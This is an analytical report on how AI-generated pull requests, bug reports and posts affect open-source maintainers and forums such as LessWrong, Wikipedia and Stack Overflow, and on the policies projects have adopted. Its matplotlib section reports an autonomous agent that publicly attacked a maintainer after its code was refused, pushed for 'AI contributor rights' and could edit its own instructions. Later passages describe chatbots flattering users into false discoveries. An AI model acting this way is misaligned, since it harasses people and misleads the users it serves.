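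curl had the same trouble on a smaller scale. Stenberg mentioned very detailed duplicates in April and later put them down to several people running the same tools. This also weakens the case for secrecy. If several strangers can find a flaw independently with common tools, an attacker probably can too. Publishing it still helps attackers who haven't looked, however, and many users are slow to install updates. curl's compromise gives up secrecy only where an attack would do limited harm. It also lets reporters search the public issues for duplicates before they submit anything.

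### Why the slop disappeared

Stenberg credits better tools. When a reader asked what curl had done to improve its reports in March, the reply from his account, bagder, was "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In an informal poll that April, people from 27 other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python, told him they saw the same trend. These projects are unlikely to have all changed their rules at once, so they probably shared at least part of the cause. Better models would also explain why reports became more accurate and more numerous at the same time.

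But within about a month, curl had stopped paying for reports, moved submissions to GitHub and moved them back. Submissions fell in February, before the good reports arrived, which suggests that either the loss of the reward or the unfamiliar submission system discouraged some people. The reward can't have been the only reason for slop, though, because a FOSDEM audience member described a 600% increase in such reports at a project that had never offered one.

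The people sending reports may also have changed. Without a reward, someone hoping for quick money has little reason to write to curl, but a security company testing its own tools still does. Joshua Rogers, a bug hunter known for using AI, welcomed the end of the bounty, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*. If careless senders left and skilled ones arrived, the average report would have improved even if the models had not. Stenberg's year of publicly criticising bad reports may also have discouraged some senders.

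These explanations can all be true at once, and the changes came too close together to tell from curl's figures how much each one mattered. Stenberg has not published a breakdown of who sent the reports or which models they used, and he says reporters rarely name their tools. A better test would be to compare projects that kept their bounties through the spring of 2026 with similar projects that dropped them. If slop disappeared equally from both groups, ending the payments probably made little difference.

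## Accounts from other open-source projects

Maintainers of other projects have published fewer figures than curl's team, and they disagree about whether AI has helped them. Some of what they report they can observe directly, such as how many pull requests arrive, how quickly contributors reply and whether a fix works. But they can only infer that a model wrote the code unless the contributor says so.

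### Morale at Godot

In February 2026 Rémi Verschelde, one of the main maintainers of the game engine Godot, wrote that AI slop was becoming "increasingly draining and demoralizing". He was responding to Adriaan de Jongh, a game developer who had complained that people were sending Godot undisclosed AI-generated changes they did not understand. Kotaku reported that more than 4,600 pull requests were open at the time. Verschelde said the maintainers had to second-guess every newcomer's pull request, several times a day, according to PCGamesN's *A recent rise in "AI slop" code submissions*. This takes time and casts suspicion even on newcomers who wrote every line themselves.

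Godot's 4,600 open pull requests are weak evidence about AI. When Godot (2026) announced stricter contribution rules on June 30, it blamed much of the backlog on a shortage of qualified reviewers that predated the AI submissions. It also considered the number partly healthy, a sign that people wanted to contribute and that maintainers were cautious about adding features. The announcement gave no count of AI-generated pull requests.

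Godot's maintainers found reviewing tedious but rewarding, because they felt they were teaching someone who might later become a maintainer. They attribute their low morale to losing that reward when a contributor merely passes their comments to a model. They are the best source on how they feel, but they are only inferring that heavy AI users learn nothing from review.

### Overload at DataFusion

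Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, software for querying large datasets. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, published in October 2026, he wrote that the number and size of pull requests had overwhelmed him over the previous 12 months. Some contributors had sent ten or more in a day, so the project limited how many each person could have open. Many pull requests came from newcomers and described the code at length but hardly explained the problem it was meant to solve.

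Lamb often received "what appear to be" unedited AI-generated responses to his review comments within minutes. He inferred from their speed and style that a model had written them. He saw no point in such exchanges, because he could give the same comments to a model himself.

The problem also affected existing contributors. Lamb used to review newcomers' work first, because the project needed more programmers and he saw helping people learn as an investment in the community. Now regular contributors often waited weeks for him, and large projects such as better planning of complex queries moved more slowly than he wanted. He admitted that some of the delay came from his habit of starting too many things at once.

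Lamb now plans to prioritize users of the software, past contributors, pull requests that other contributors have approved, and established GitHub accounts. He accepts that this makes it harder for newcomers to build a record. He also thinks open source has become much less valuable as a way to learn programming, because AI tools teach well and answer faster than an overworked maintainer. Godot has similar complaints but wants to protect the mentoring of newcomers.

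### The closure of Jazzband

Jazzband was a collective that maintained dozens of Python projects and let anyone who joined change the code. In March 2026 its founder, Jannis Leidel, announced in *Sunsetting Jazzband* that it would wind down. He wrote that a flood of AI-generated spam had made such open access unsafe, but also that the collective had long depended too heavily on him. His announcement supports the claim that AI contributed to the closure, but not that Jazzband would have survived without it.

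### Better patches at SwiftTerm

Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library that developers use to put a command-line window in their programs. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of its pull requests now involve AI in some way, and he is grateful for the change. People used to report bugs, which he fixed if he had a free evening. Now they often send detailed pull requests.

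The early AI-written fixes he describes were wrong or superficial. He found them in forks, which are copies of a project that other people edit, not in his own review queue. In one fork, someone had apparently set an agent to fix all of SwiftTerm's open issues, and none of the results was worth merging. He writes that AI-written fixes have become roughly right over the past year, though many are still just the quickest way to pass a test and need more work.

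De Icaza regards every pull request as evidence that a user ran into a real problem. This may be true of SwiftTerm, but it isn't true everywhere, as shown by the spelling corrections Neil received from someone he suspected of padding a profile. De Icaza has Claude and ChatGPT review each patch, at his own expense, before he reads it line by line, and he sometimes finishes patches that their senders have abandoned. He says the AI reviews find design faults that would take him hours to trace, but he gives no figures for his review time before and after he began using them, so it isn't clear how much time he saves overall.

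He still complains about the "Promptsplainer", someone who gets a confident explanation or a sprawling patch from a model and uses it to overrule experienced maintainers. When a maintainer points out a flaw, this person pastes the comment into a chatbot and pastes back the output. Lamb describes much the same behaviour, as did Stenberg when he spoke of talking to a chatbot through a human.

Lamb no longer wants to spend much time on such exchanges, while de Icaza sees a chance to coach the person in between. De Icaza says that even an occasional Promptsplainer can enrage a maintainer, which suggests that he meets fewer of them than Lamb does.

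De Icaza also offered Godot a small bug fix that his team already used in its own products, and he disclosed that he had used AI. Godot rejected the fix under its AI rules. His team has 60 to 80 more improvements in its own copy of the engine, and he says AI has made such copies so easy to maintain that his team has little reason to argue with the project. He infers that such rules encourage other people to hide their use of AI, which is plausible given Schilke and Reimann's finding that disclosing AI use lowers trust.

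### An agent attacks a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib. He had found a small change that would make the library faster and opened an issue for newcomers with the solution and timings. Shambaugh explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that writing the issue took longer than making the change himself would have, but he wanted to give a beginner an easy first contribution.

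On February 10 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request with the change. Its description repeated the issue's timings, including a drop from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds for one operation, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of *PR #31132*. The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets a model work through its own accounts with little supervision. Shambaugh closed the pull request because the issue was meant for people. The matplotlib project also required a person to be involved in any new code contribution.

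The agent, crabby-rathbun, then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping. It posted the link under the pull request with the words "Judge the code, not the coder" (Willison, 2026). In a second post, *Two Hours of War*, it attributed the refusal to Shambaugh's ego and proposed documenting future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". According to a copy of that post on Longterm Wiki, the agent had also looked through his earlier contributions for similar work. It later published an apology.

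The complaint was partly accurate, since Shambaugh had refused the code because of who submitted it. But after further discussion, the maintainers decided that the speed-up depended too much on the machine it ran on to be worth having, so they would not have merged it from anyone.

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where people had followed a link directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then published an article quoting him, and later admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

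The agent's operator came forward anonymously after the attack, and Shambaugh published their account in a later post. The operator described a "social experiment" in which the agent was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. They had told it to blog often, and when it asked them about comments, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack post or reading it before it appeared, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

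The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It included a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructions not to stand down when it was right and to champion free speech. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of those lines had appeared. The instruction not to stand down sets this case apart from most concerns about sycophancy, which involve models that give in too easily.

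Shambaugh's personal estimate was a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, 20% that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a person had posed as an agent. The timing supports the first explanation, because the pull request, the attack and the apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the long posts appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them. But the operator is anonymous, nobody can verify the personality file, and the only activity records come from GitHub. The public record can't show whether anyone told the agent to post what it did.

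### ESLint stops paying contributors

ESLint is a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes. From 2022, the project paid people outside its team for substantial contributions, including documentation and help for users. The money came from a pool that was initially $1,000 a month and later 10% of the project's monthly income. The project's creator, Nicholas Zakas, announced the end of the programme on November 13, 2026, in ESLint's *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026).

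Payments fell from $7,900 in 2022 to $4,500 the next year, then rose to $14,100 in 2024 and $24,680 in 2025, for a four-year total of $51,180. The team was happy to receive AI-generated contributions but had decided not to pay for them, because the pool was meant to reward people who took the time to learn how ESLint worked. It therefore had to determine who had written each pull request. It asked contributors to disclose AI use, but some did not, so the team looked for signs of AI use, which became harder to find as models improved. Zakas wrote that cost was not the reason for stopping the payments, and he did not blame bad code either.

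Other people, whom Zakas called "AI monitors", also began policing the payments. They commented on pull requests to insist that AI had written them, searched the monthly payment reports for suspects, and sent him private warnings about particular accounts. He wrote that this "took the joy out of the contributor pool".

Zakas saw the accusations and private messages himself. His statement that AI-generated pull requests now dominate the project is less certain, because he gives no count and says the team struggled to identify them. The claim may well be true, but it relies partly on the same kind of judgement that the team no longer trusted for deciding payments.

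ESLint made this decision while still using AI in its own work. On the same day, it released a version in which one processing step ran more than three times faster in a benchmark on some systems, thanks to improvements made "primarily with AI assistance". The payments failed because they depended on how a person had worked, which the team could not verify. A programme that paid for results, however they were produced, would not have needed that check, but it would also have paid people for what Zakas called "pointing tokens at ESLint".

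### Differences between the projects

These projects differ in size and in what people gain by contributing, and the accounts date from different parts of 2026.

| Project | Date of account | Indication of size | Likely reasons to contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib | February | About 130 million downloads a month | Learning; in the agent's case, an experiment |
| Jazzband | March | Dozens of projects | Sharing the upkeep of software that members used |
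| Godot | February and June | Over 4,600 open pull requests | Improving the engine; learning |
| DataFusion | October | No comparable figure | Users' own needs; experimenting with AI |
| ESLint | November | About 70.7 million downloads a week at the end of 2025 | Improving the tool; payment, for those who knew of it |
| SwiftTerm | November | No comparable figure | Fixing a problem met in use |

The matplotlib figure comes from Longterm Wiki's copy of Shambaugh's first post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, and the ESLint figure comes from ESLint's review of 2025. Downloads show how much people use a program, not how many people can review its code. The number of AI-assisted pull requests also depends on the total a project receives. A small library that receives ten a month has eight AI-assisted ones to deal with if 80% involve AI, while a project that receives 300 has 30 even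 if only 10% do. De Icaza acknowledges that his way of reviewing would be hard to scale up in projects where a few maintainers are already overstretched.

Contributors' motives may explain more of the disagreement than the tools do. De Icaza values AI-assisted patches because he believes they come from users with real problems, and Lamb now puts users first for much the same reason. Popular projects also attract people with less interest in the software. Craig McLuckie, co-founder of the software company Stacklok, told RedMonk that issues labelled for beginners once attracted ambitious young engineers who became regular contributors. By early 2026, he said, such a label brought a flood of low-quality AI-generated code within 24 hours.

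Payment seems to explain less. Most first-time contributors to ESLint had not heard of the payment pool before they submitted their work, and Godot's complaints do not involve a bounty.

Better models could explain why de Icaza's patches improved during the year, but Lamb was still overwhelmed in October. Both accounts can be true, because much of Lamb's complaint is about changes that are of little use to the project even when a model writes them correctly. curl's security team had a similar experience when accurate reports replaced invented ones.

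Some poor pull requests to the drawing tool tldraw began with issues that its founder, Steve Ruiz, had created with AI. He used AI scripts to turn his hasty notes into issues, some of which contained invented details. RedMonk reported that contributors gave these issues to their own AI tools, which produced bad pull requests. A maintainer who saw only the pull requests could easily have blamed the contributors alone.

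Some of the complaints come from people who favor AI. In *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, Wiles (2026), a member of the steering council of the web framework Django, calls himself "pretty AI pilled" and says AI removes most of the annoyance from his programming. But he also describes a "slop tsunami" that is burning out maintainers of popular projects.

The matplotlib case shows that an agent's account can publish an attack on a maintainer, and the SwiftTerm case shows that AI-assisted pull requests don't always leave a maintainer worse off. But these six cases can't show how common either experience is, because maintainers with something striking to report are more likely to write about it. The accounts also lack comparison groups, so they can't separate the effect of AI from that of a reviewer shortage or a project's growing popularity.

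Researchers could still get better evidence from some of these decisions. ESLint ended its payments on November 13, so they could compare how the number and quality of outsiders' pull requests changed after that date with the change at similar projects that never paid. DataFusion's limit on open pull requests would allow a similar comparison, especially if its maintainers also recorded how long they spent on review.

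## AI-written posts and articles in technical communities

A question-and-answer site has no equivalent of automated tests, so someone who knows the subject has to read an answer to find out whether it is right. Stack Overflow banned answers written with ChatGPT in December 2022, days after the chatbot's release, because too many of them were wrong, according to Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*. The moderators also complained that users had posted thousands of these answers, many of which someone with expertise had to read in detail before it was clear that they were bad. This had "effectively swamped" the volunteers who check posts, as ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform* reported.

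Users who broke the ban faced sanctions even if their posts would otherwise have been acceptable. Moderators therefore had to judge whether an answer was AI-written as well as whether it was correct. In late May 2023 the company that runs the site told them to stop removing posts and suspending people on mere suspicion of AI use, because it thought they were punishing genuine contributors. Many moderators believed this made the ban unenforceable and went on strike from June 5. The ban stayed in place, and they returned in August after the two sides agreed on which signs of AI use could justify action.

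Stack Overflow's ban on AI-generated answers seems to have changed behaviour even though it was hard to enforce. *Unraveling the Impact* compares changes in language and voting on Stack Overflow with those on Reddit, which had no such ban, and finds that Stack Overflow's users began writing their answers differently.

### Wrong answers and missing questions

The moderators were right about the quality of early ChatGPT answers. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), Kabir and colleagues gave ChatGPT 517 questions from the site and found errors in 52% of its answers. Programmers in a small follow-up experiment overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Current models answer routine programming questions far better, so this reason for the ban is now much weaker. The second reason has weakened less, because volunteers would still have to read thousands of mostly correct answers to find the bad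 ones.

Activity on Stack Overflow also fell after ChatGPT appeared. Bad answers could have driven people away, or people could have started asking a chatbot instead. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. Within six months, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to those sites. The quality of posts, as measured by users' votes, did not change significantly.

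This fits a move to chatbots better than a flood of bad answers, which should have lowered the votes. A ban on generated answers can't bring back people who now ask a chatbot instead. Their questions and the chatbots' answers stay in private conversations, where other programmers can't find or correct them.

### A rule for conversation

Hacker News bans generated and AI-edited comments for a different reason. Its guidelines say the site "is for conversation between humans". An entirely correct comment can still break this rule, so better models do not weaken the case for it.

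The Hacker News moderators resisted writing the rule down for some time. In 2025, the moderator dang explained that the site had never allowed generated comments, but he gave three reasons for his reluctance to add this to the guidelines: it arguably followed from the existing ones, AI use was changing quickly, and the community was handling the problem fairly well. That December, a user asked in *Ask HN* whether the site should forbid replies that amounted to "I asked Gemini, and Gemini said". The user objected that long generated texts got in the way of reading what other people thought. People who post such replies admit to using AI, but disclosure doesn't solve that problem.

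### LessWrong's labelled blocks

LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and AI where researchers also publish technical work. Its 2025 *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* required authors who used AI to add significant value and vouch for everything in the result. It suggested spending at least one minute per 50 words. It also told authors to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant, which in practice banned AI writing. The moderators admitted in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* that they enforced this ban fairly consistently on newcomers and "very inconsistently" on everyone else.

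That update, from March 2026, allows AI-written text if the author puts it in a block that names the model. It classifies text as follows:

| How the author produced the text | Needs a label? |
|---|---|
| A model wrote it | Yes |
| A model wrote it and a person revised it | Yes |
| A person wrote it and a model substantially revised it | Yes |
| A person wrote it and a model lightly edited it | No |
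| A person wrote it, using facts or arguments found with a model's help | No, unless it borrows the model's wording |
| Computer code | No |

Software now automatically rejects posts that look too much like unlabelled AI text, including posts by established users. First-time authors face a near-complete ban.

The moderators argue that AI-written text is unreliable testimony about what its named author believes. When someone writes that a result surprised them, readers learn something about that person's beliefs and how firmly they hold them. If a model wrote the sentence, the author may have to admit, when questioned, that they aren't that confident. This argument assumes only that the named author didn't choose the words, so it applies whether or not models have beliefs. One moderator put more weight on a different promise, that the author thought each statement interesting enough to be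 worth a reader's time.

Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the internal workings of AI models, objected. He often dictates a rough draft, has Gemini turn it into prose that imitates his earlier writing, and edits the result. As he read the rule, he would have had to label four of his popular posts as AI-written, and he said he would rather have broken the rule or published them elsewhere. The moderators replied that the posts were fine. All four had scored 0.0 on the forum's AI detector, and none looked like slop.

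This exchange shows that the rule is looser in practice than its wording. An author who edits a model's prose until it reads like their own will pass, although the table seems to require a label. Nanda proposed letting authors state that they stood by a text as if they had written it. A moderator replied that people are surprisingly bad at judging whether this is true, and that even well-regarded users often got it wrong.

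Another author was dictating a long series of posts and having Claude tidy them up. Two-thirds of the way through, he wrote that the results seemed no worse than his normal writing. He later reported that the transcripts were "basically useless" and that he was rewriting the posts by hand. He mostly blamed his own dictation, which had left out steps that other readers would need. He had missed those gaps because the tidied text read fluently and he already understood the material.

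### Newcomers with a breakthrough

In July 2025 the LessWrong moderator Raemon wrote in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an "emergent, recursive process" they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. The posts generally looked AI-written, and the evidence was usually a conversation in which the user had prompted the model to play a newly conscious AI. A colleague's table then put the average at about eight a day, up from less than one, so Raemon was evidently right that the problem was growing quickly but had overestimated it by about a factor of two. Eight months later Raemon recalled the original figure as 15 to 20.

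The chatbots were also directing people to the forum. One user spent 20 minutes asking several models where to publish such material, and all of them suggested LessWrong. The count is therefore weak evidence of how common these experiences are among chatbot users in general.

Raemon asked for an article that might talk these users out of their beliefs, and another member wrote *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*. It explains that models are very good at inferring what a user wants from small clues. It quotes someone who treated a chatbot's consciousness as a working hypothesis, asked leading questions, got leading answers and ended up in a mental health facility. The same process can mislead a serious amateur researcher, with the model responding as an admiring assistant. Asking it to be "brutally honest" doesn't help much, because a model that condemns everything is no more informative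 than one that praises everything. A companion post from that September, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, advises people to check their ideas even when they feel sure, since far more people have been fooled than have made a discovery.

Studies of real conversations support this account. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes chats in which a model praised users' theories of physics or mathematics with words such as "GENIUS" and "PhD-LEVEL" in about 15 to 60 exchanges per conversation. The users began uncertain and ended by claiming to have explained dark matter or unified physics. The model rarely challenged them or suggested consulting an expert. In one log from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a user asked a chatbot for mind-blowing insights and developed a "Stillness Wave Theory" with it.

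These logs strengthen the evidence for the second step from sycophancy to slop, because they show people gaining confidence during ordinary use rather than in a staged experiment. They can't show how confident the same people would have become alone or with a more critical model. The researchers also didn't follow users from the conversation to a forum, and LessWrong's moderators see only the finished post. The evidence therefore covers both conversations and posts, but doesn't trace any one person from one to the other.

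The submissions have since become harder to judge. By early 2026, Raemon was seeing fewer posts about awakened chatbots and more that described plausible machine-learning experiments. The people submitting these typically said they were not experts but had made a good-faith effort to check the work with ChatGPT. They used the right technical terms but didn't explain why the experiment should be interesting. The moderators disagreed about whether a couple of these posts were legitimate. Later, Raemon began hearing from users who said Claude had asked them to help it reach its creators. He was fairly confident this was another form of role-play, but he felt worse about dismissing these people because they seemed to be trying to do the right thing.

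Moderators can screen this material only because they don't read most of it closely. One of them estimated that the team spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting about a dozen obviously AI-written posts, or roughly 25 to 75 seconds each. Evaluating the ideas would take hours. An amateur who made a real discovery but whose post read like a chatbot's would probably be rejected too. That risk has grown as models have become capable of original research, because a chatbot's involvement in a discovery is no longer a good enough reason to dismiss it.

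### English Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors have dealt with AI-written text for longer than most forums have, and they have steadily tightened their rules. In 2023 they considered a ban too harsh because some experienced editors found AI useful for starting drafts. By August 2025, one reviewer described being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". That month, the English-language edition began letting editors nominate suspected AI-written articles for speedy deletion, without the usual discussion of about a week.

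The clearest signs of AI writing are leftover chatbot text, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", and references that are invented or irrelevant. Reviewers can check these quickly, and they matter whoever wrote the article, because they show that nobody read it properly before submitting it. Editors also look for stylistic habits, including frequent em dashes, "moreover", promotional words like "breathtaking", and curly quotation marks. These are much weaker evidence, since plenty of people write "moreover" and word processors produce curly quotation marks automatically.

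In March 2026 English Wikipedia prohibited the use of language models to write or rewrite article content. It made exceptions for copyediting one's own writing and for translating articles from other language editions. The sites now differ most over these milder uses of AI:

| Site | AI-written text | AI editing of one's own text | AI translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News comments | Banned | Banned | Not mentioned in the rule |
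| LessWrong, established authors | Allowed with a label | Light editing allowed | Direct translation allowed |
| English Wikipedia articles | Banned | Copyediting allowed | Allowed from other editions |

The differences largely follow from what readers want. Wikipedia's readers need statements that match the cited sources, and it hardly matters to them whose voice they are reading. The Wiki Education Foundation, which trains new editors, warned in January 2026 that AI-written text often did not match the sources it cited. Hacker News's readers want to know what another person thinks, and that is harder to tell even when AI has only polished the person's comment.

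### How much text is AI-written

*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks et al., Princeton, 2024) reports that detectors flagged about 5% of roughly 3,000 English articles created in August 2024. The researchers had set the detectors to flag no more than 1% of articles from before ChatGPT, so about 30 of the roughly 150 flagged articles could be false positives. The detectors also miss some AI-written text, so the true share could be higher or lower than 5%. Some of the flagged articles promoted businesses or political interests, but others covered harmless topics, and their authors had probably used AI only to help with the writing.

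Researchers can also estimate the share of AI text in a collection without judging any single document. Models use certain words more often than people do, so a sudden rise in those words indicates how much of the text models have altered. *Mapping the Increasing Use of LLMs in Scientific Papers* (Liang et al., 2024) used this method to estimate that models had substantially modified up to 17.5% of sentences in computer science abstracts by February 2024, compared with about 6% in mathematics. In tests on mixtures with a known share of AI text, the method's estimates were off by less than 3.5 percentage points.

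Neither figure measures slop, because a researcher who has a model polish a careful abstract counts the same as one who has a model invent it. Both also date from 2024, and AI use has grown a great deal since. The evidence on software documentation is weaker still. Baltes and colleagues found developers complaining about generated tutorials, but complaints can't show what proportion of tutorials are AI-generated.

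### Fluent prose and second-language writers

Before language models, a clear and well-organised post was some evidence that its author had thought about the subject. One LessWrong commenter called writing a "proof-of-work that LLM use radically reduces, if not destroys". Galdin and Silbert measured the same loss of a signal of effort in job applications. According to *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, a paper written with a model reads the same whether its idea is valuable or worthless, so experienced readers who have worked through dozens of worthless ones give up at the first sign of AI prose.

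Prose quality was always an unfair signal because it favoured people who write easily in English over others with equally good ideas. AI editing removes some of that disadvantage, and banning AI editing would restore it. One LessWrong author who defended AI drafting described his own unaided prose as clunky and often ungrammatical. A moderator replied that making prose flow isn't the hard part of writing, but it can be for people who struggle to write fluently.

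Gwern's *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* suggested a compromise in 2024: people could post AI-written text if a person had first improved it enough to be worth reading, or if they presented it as a sample of what a model writes. Moderators would then judge the result instead of the method, but they would have to read each post in the minute or so they have for it.

Advice to second-language writers has changed as AI tools have changed. In July 2025, *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* recommended against AI translation because readers would notice the model's style and assume the worst, whereas broken English was probably less of a warning sign. By October 2026, LessWrong was advising people to write in their own language and ask a model for a word-for-word translation, with no rewriting or embellishment. Its moderators had found that these translations usually read naturally and didn't trigger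 their detectors.

How readers respond to AI text also depends on whether they notice that it is AI-written. During the discussion of LessWrong's rules, a commenter posted a version of his own argument written by Claude Opus 4.6, and said it was more concise and had taken a tenth of the time. Raemon found it "kinda contentless" beside the original, and another reader had to force himself through it. The commenter then reread it carefully and agreed with them. He concluded that AI text is good enough at first glance that people forget to criticise it as they would their own. All these readers knew which version was AI-written, so some of their dislike may have come from the label.

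Labels can also fail because readers miss them or because they put readers off. LessWrong marked its AI blocks with a slightly different typeface, and several readers couldn't see the difference. Nanda worried that those who did notice would learn to skip the blocks. An author who follows the labeling rule therefore risks losing readers for text that may be good.

### False accusations

In the best-known study of wrongful suspicion, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English-exam essays by second-language writers. On average, the detectors wrongly classed 61% of the essays as AI-written, but they rarely made this mistake with essays by American schoolchildren. This is probably because they treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. Newer detectors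 may do much better, so the 61% figure shouldn't be applied to the software that forums use now.

Even a good detector makes some mistakes when a site applies it to every post. LessWrong published about 500 posts in February 2026. If people had written all of them and the detector had wrongly flagged 1%, it would have rejected about five posts that month.

People make the same mistake without software. Hacker News's moderators regard calling another commenter a bot as a new version of calling them a shill, which the site's rules discourage. One moderator has apologised for misreading such a case. ESLint had similar trouble with the "AI monitors" who searched its payment reports for suspects.

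Writers accused of posting AI-written text have few ways to prove they wrote it themselves. One of LessWrong's standard reasons for rejection is that a post is "not obviously not" AI-written, and the author must then convince the moderators by private message that they are a real person. Nanda could point to four popular posts and a long record on the site, which a newcomer writing in a second language would not have.

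## Rules on bans, disclosure and responsibility

Open-source projects generally wrote their rules on AI later than Stack Overflow did, and most still have none. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched 1,000 of the most popular active projects on GitHub and found such rules in 118. A few months later, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, found them in 245 of 2,000 projects, again about 12%. Both searches covered only certain files, so some projects may have rules elsewhere. *You can contribute if you* notes that nobody knows whether the remaining projects handle AI informally or have not yet had a problem with it.

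Of the 118 policies in the first study, 51% welcomed AI-assisted work, 27% permitted it without encouraging it, and 22% discouraged it. About half (51%) required contributors to disclose AI use, and 74% required a person to oversee the work. The second study covered 281 policies, including those it added from 36 well-known projects and organisations. Of the 281, 83% permitted or encouraged AI-written code and 15% forbade it.

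Hora and colleagues see no sign that restrictions are increasing, but the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. The first study counted the social network software Mastodon as discouraging AI because its developers "generally do not encourage" it, which is not a ban. Part of the drop from 22% to 15% may therefore be due to the change of category.

The rules are also new and still changing. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 separate AI policy files. Projects had created 84 of them in 2026 and had already revised about half.

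### Bans

Gentoo, a version of Linux maintained largely by volunteers, adopted one of the earliest bans. On April 14, 2024, its council voted unanimously to forbid any contribution made with the help of AI language tools (Górny, 2024). The council left room to reconsider if someone could show that a particular tool raised no copyright, ethical or quality concerns. According to heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code*, Górny accepted that knowledgeable people could use language models well, but did not trust every contributor to do so. The ban's wording was unchanged in August 2025, when zyxhere (2025) quoted it to developers drafting their own rule. The database tool PostgREST has adopted almost the same sentence.

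QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, banned AI-generated content in 2025, mainly for legal reasons. Its contributors must certify, under a standard statement, the Developer's Certificate of Origin, that they have the right to submit their code. QEMU's developers did not see how anyone could certify this for a model's output, which might reproduce copyrighted code from the model's training data. Berrangé and Armbruster, in *[PATCH v3 3/3] docs*, presented the ban as a strict starting point that the project could relax later.

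A year later, Bonzini (2026), in *[PATCH v2] docs/devel* proposed relaxing QEMU's ban on AI-assisted code. He argued that projects accepting such code had not run into serious legal trouble, and that better tools had made a complete ban harder to justify. His draft would allow AI for mechanical changes, tests, documentation, and bug fixes of up to 20 lines, all of which QEMU could easily remove if a copyright problem emerged. Anything larger would need a maintainer's agreement in advance.

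Developers were still discussing the draft on May 30, 2026. Peter Maydell objected that the exception for larger changes did not fit the legal argument. He reasoned that a maintainer can volunteer for extra review work, but a copyright problem would affect the whole project. He was also wary of AI-written documentation, because tests can't check it and it might describe what the code does instead of what its authors intended. Michael Tsirkin replied that AI was very helpful to people whose first language isn't English.

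Debian, another volunteer-run version of Linux, put the question to a vote of its developers in August 2026. The proposed ban covered Debian's own work but not the thousands of outside programs it distributes, so Debian would still have shipped AI-written code. The drafter took some ideas and wording from Gentoo's ban and the AI policy of Codeberg, a code-hosting site, according to Debian's *General Resolution* (2026).

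The developers ranked nine options, so any two can be compared. The ban needed a three-to-one majority in its favour because it would have amended Debian's founding principles, but it lost to "none of the above" by 257 to 144. The winning option neither endorses nor prohibits AI, holds all contributions to the same standards, and encourages disclosure without requiring it. It won by 203 to 148 against an option that asked contributors to disclose significant AI use (Debian, 2026). But an option headed "Avoid the use of LLM: climate destruction is a deal breaker" beat "none of the above" by 225 to 176, so ethical objections to AI evidently had wider support than the outright ban.

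### Different reasons lead to different rules

The analyst firm RedMonk compared the AI policies of 86 open-source organisations and sorted their concerns into quality, copyright and ethics. Reviewer time is a fourth concern, because even a correct, lawful patch takes time to check. Projects often cite several of these concerns together, but each supports a different rule and would weaken under different conditions.

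| Reason | Rule that fits it | What would weaken the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Tests and other evidence for every change | More accurate models |
| Copyright | A ban, or a limit to code that is easy to remove | Court rulings, or years without disputes |
| Ethics | A ban, even on perfect code | Changes in how AI companies obtain data and energy |
| Reviewer time | Limits on size or number, or closure to outsiders | More reviewers, or quicker review |

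In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) found a similar split among 67 prominent projects and communities. Fourteen (21%) treated AI-generated work as a risk that ordinary review could not handle, and tried to keep it out. Another 40 (60%) allowed it under special rules on disclosure, responsibility or testing. The remaining 13 (19%) relied on general quality standards. curl is in the last group because its contributors have the same licensing and quality obligations whether or not they use AI.

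These percentages describe the 67 cases, not open source in general, because Yang and colleagues found many of the cases by following links from one policy to another. The groups also overlap. Of the 40 projects with special rules, 43% excluded some kinds of AI-generated work, such as pull requests written entirely by a model.

A project that bans AI because its output is poor has to revisit the ban as models improve. This doesn't apply to a ban based on how AI companies gather their training data. Debian's proposed ban combined both arguments with concerns about copyright and the strain on reviewers. Someone who thought current models wrote good packaging code could reject the quality argument and still support the ban.

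### Disclosure

Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, has one of the strictest disclosure rules. Contributors must report all AI use, name the tool, and state how much of the work it did. They must also be able to explain the change without AI. By August 2026 the project had added a public list of people who submit obvious slop. The project blocks anyone on the list from contributing again, and other projects may consult the list.

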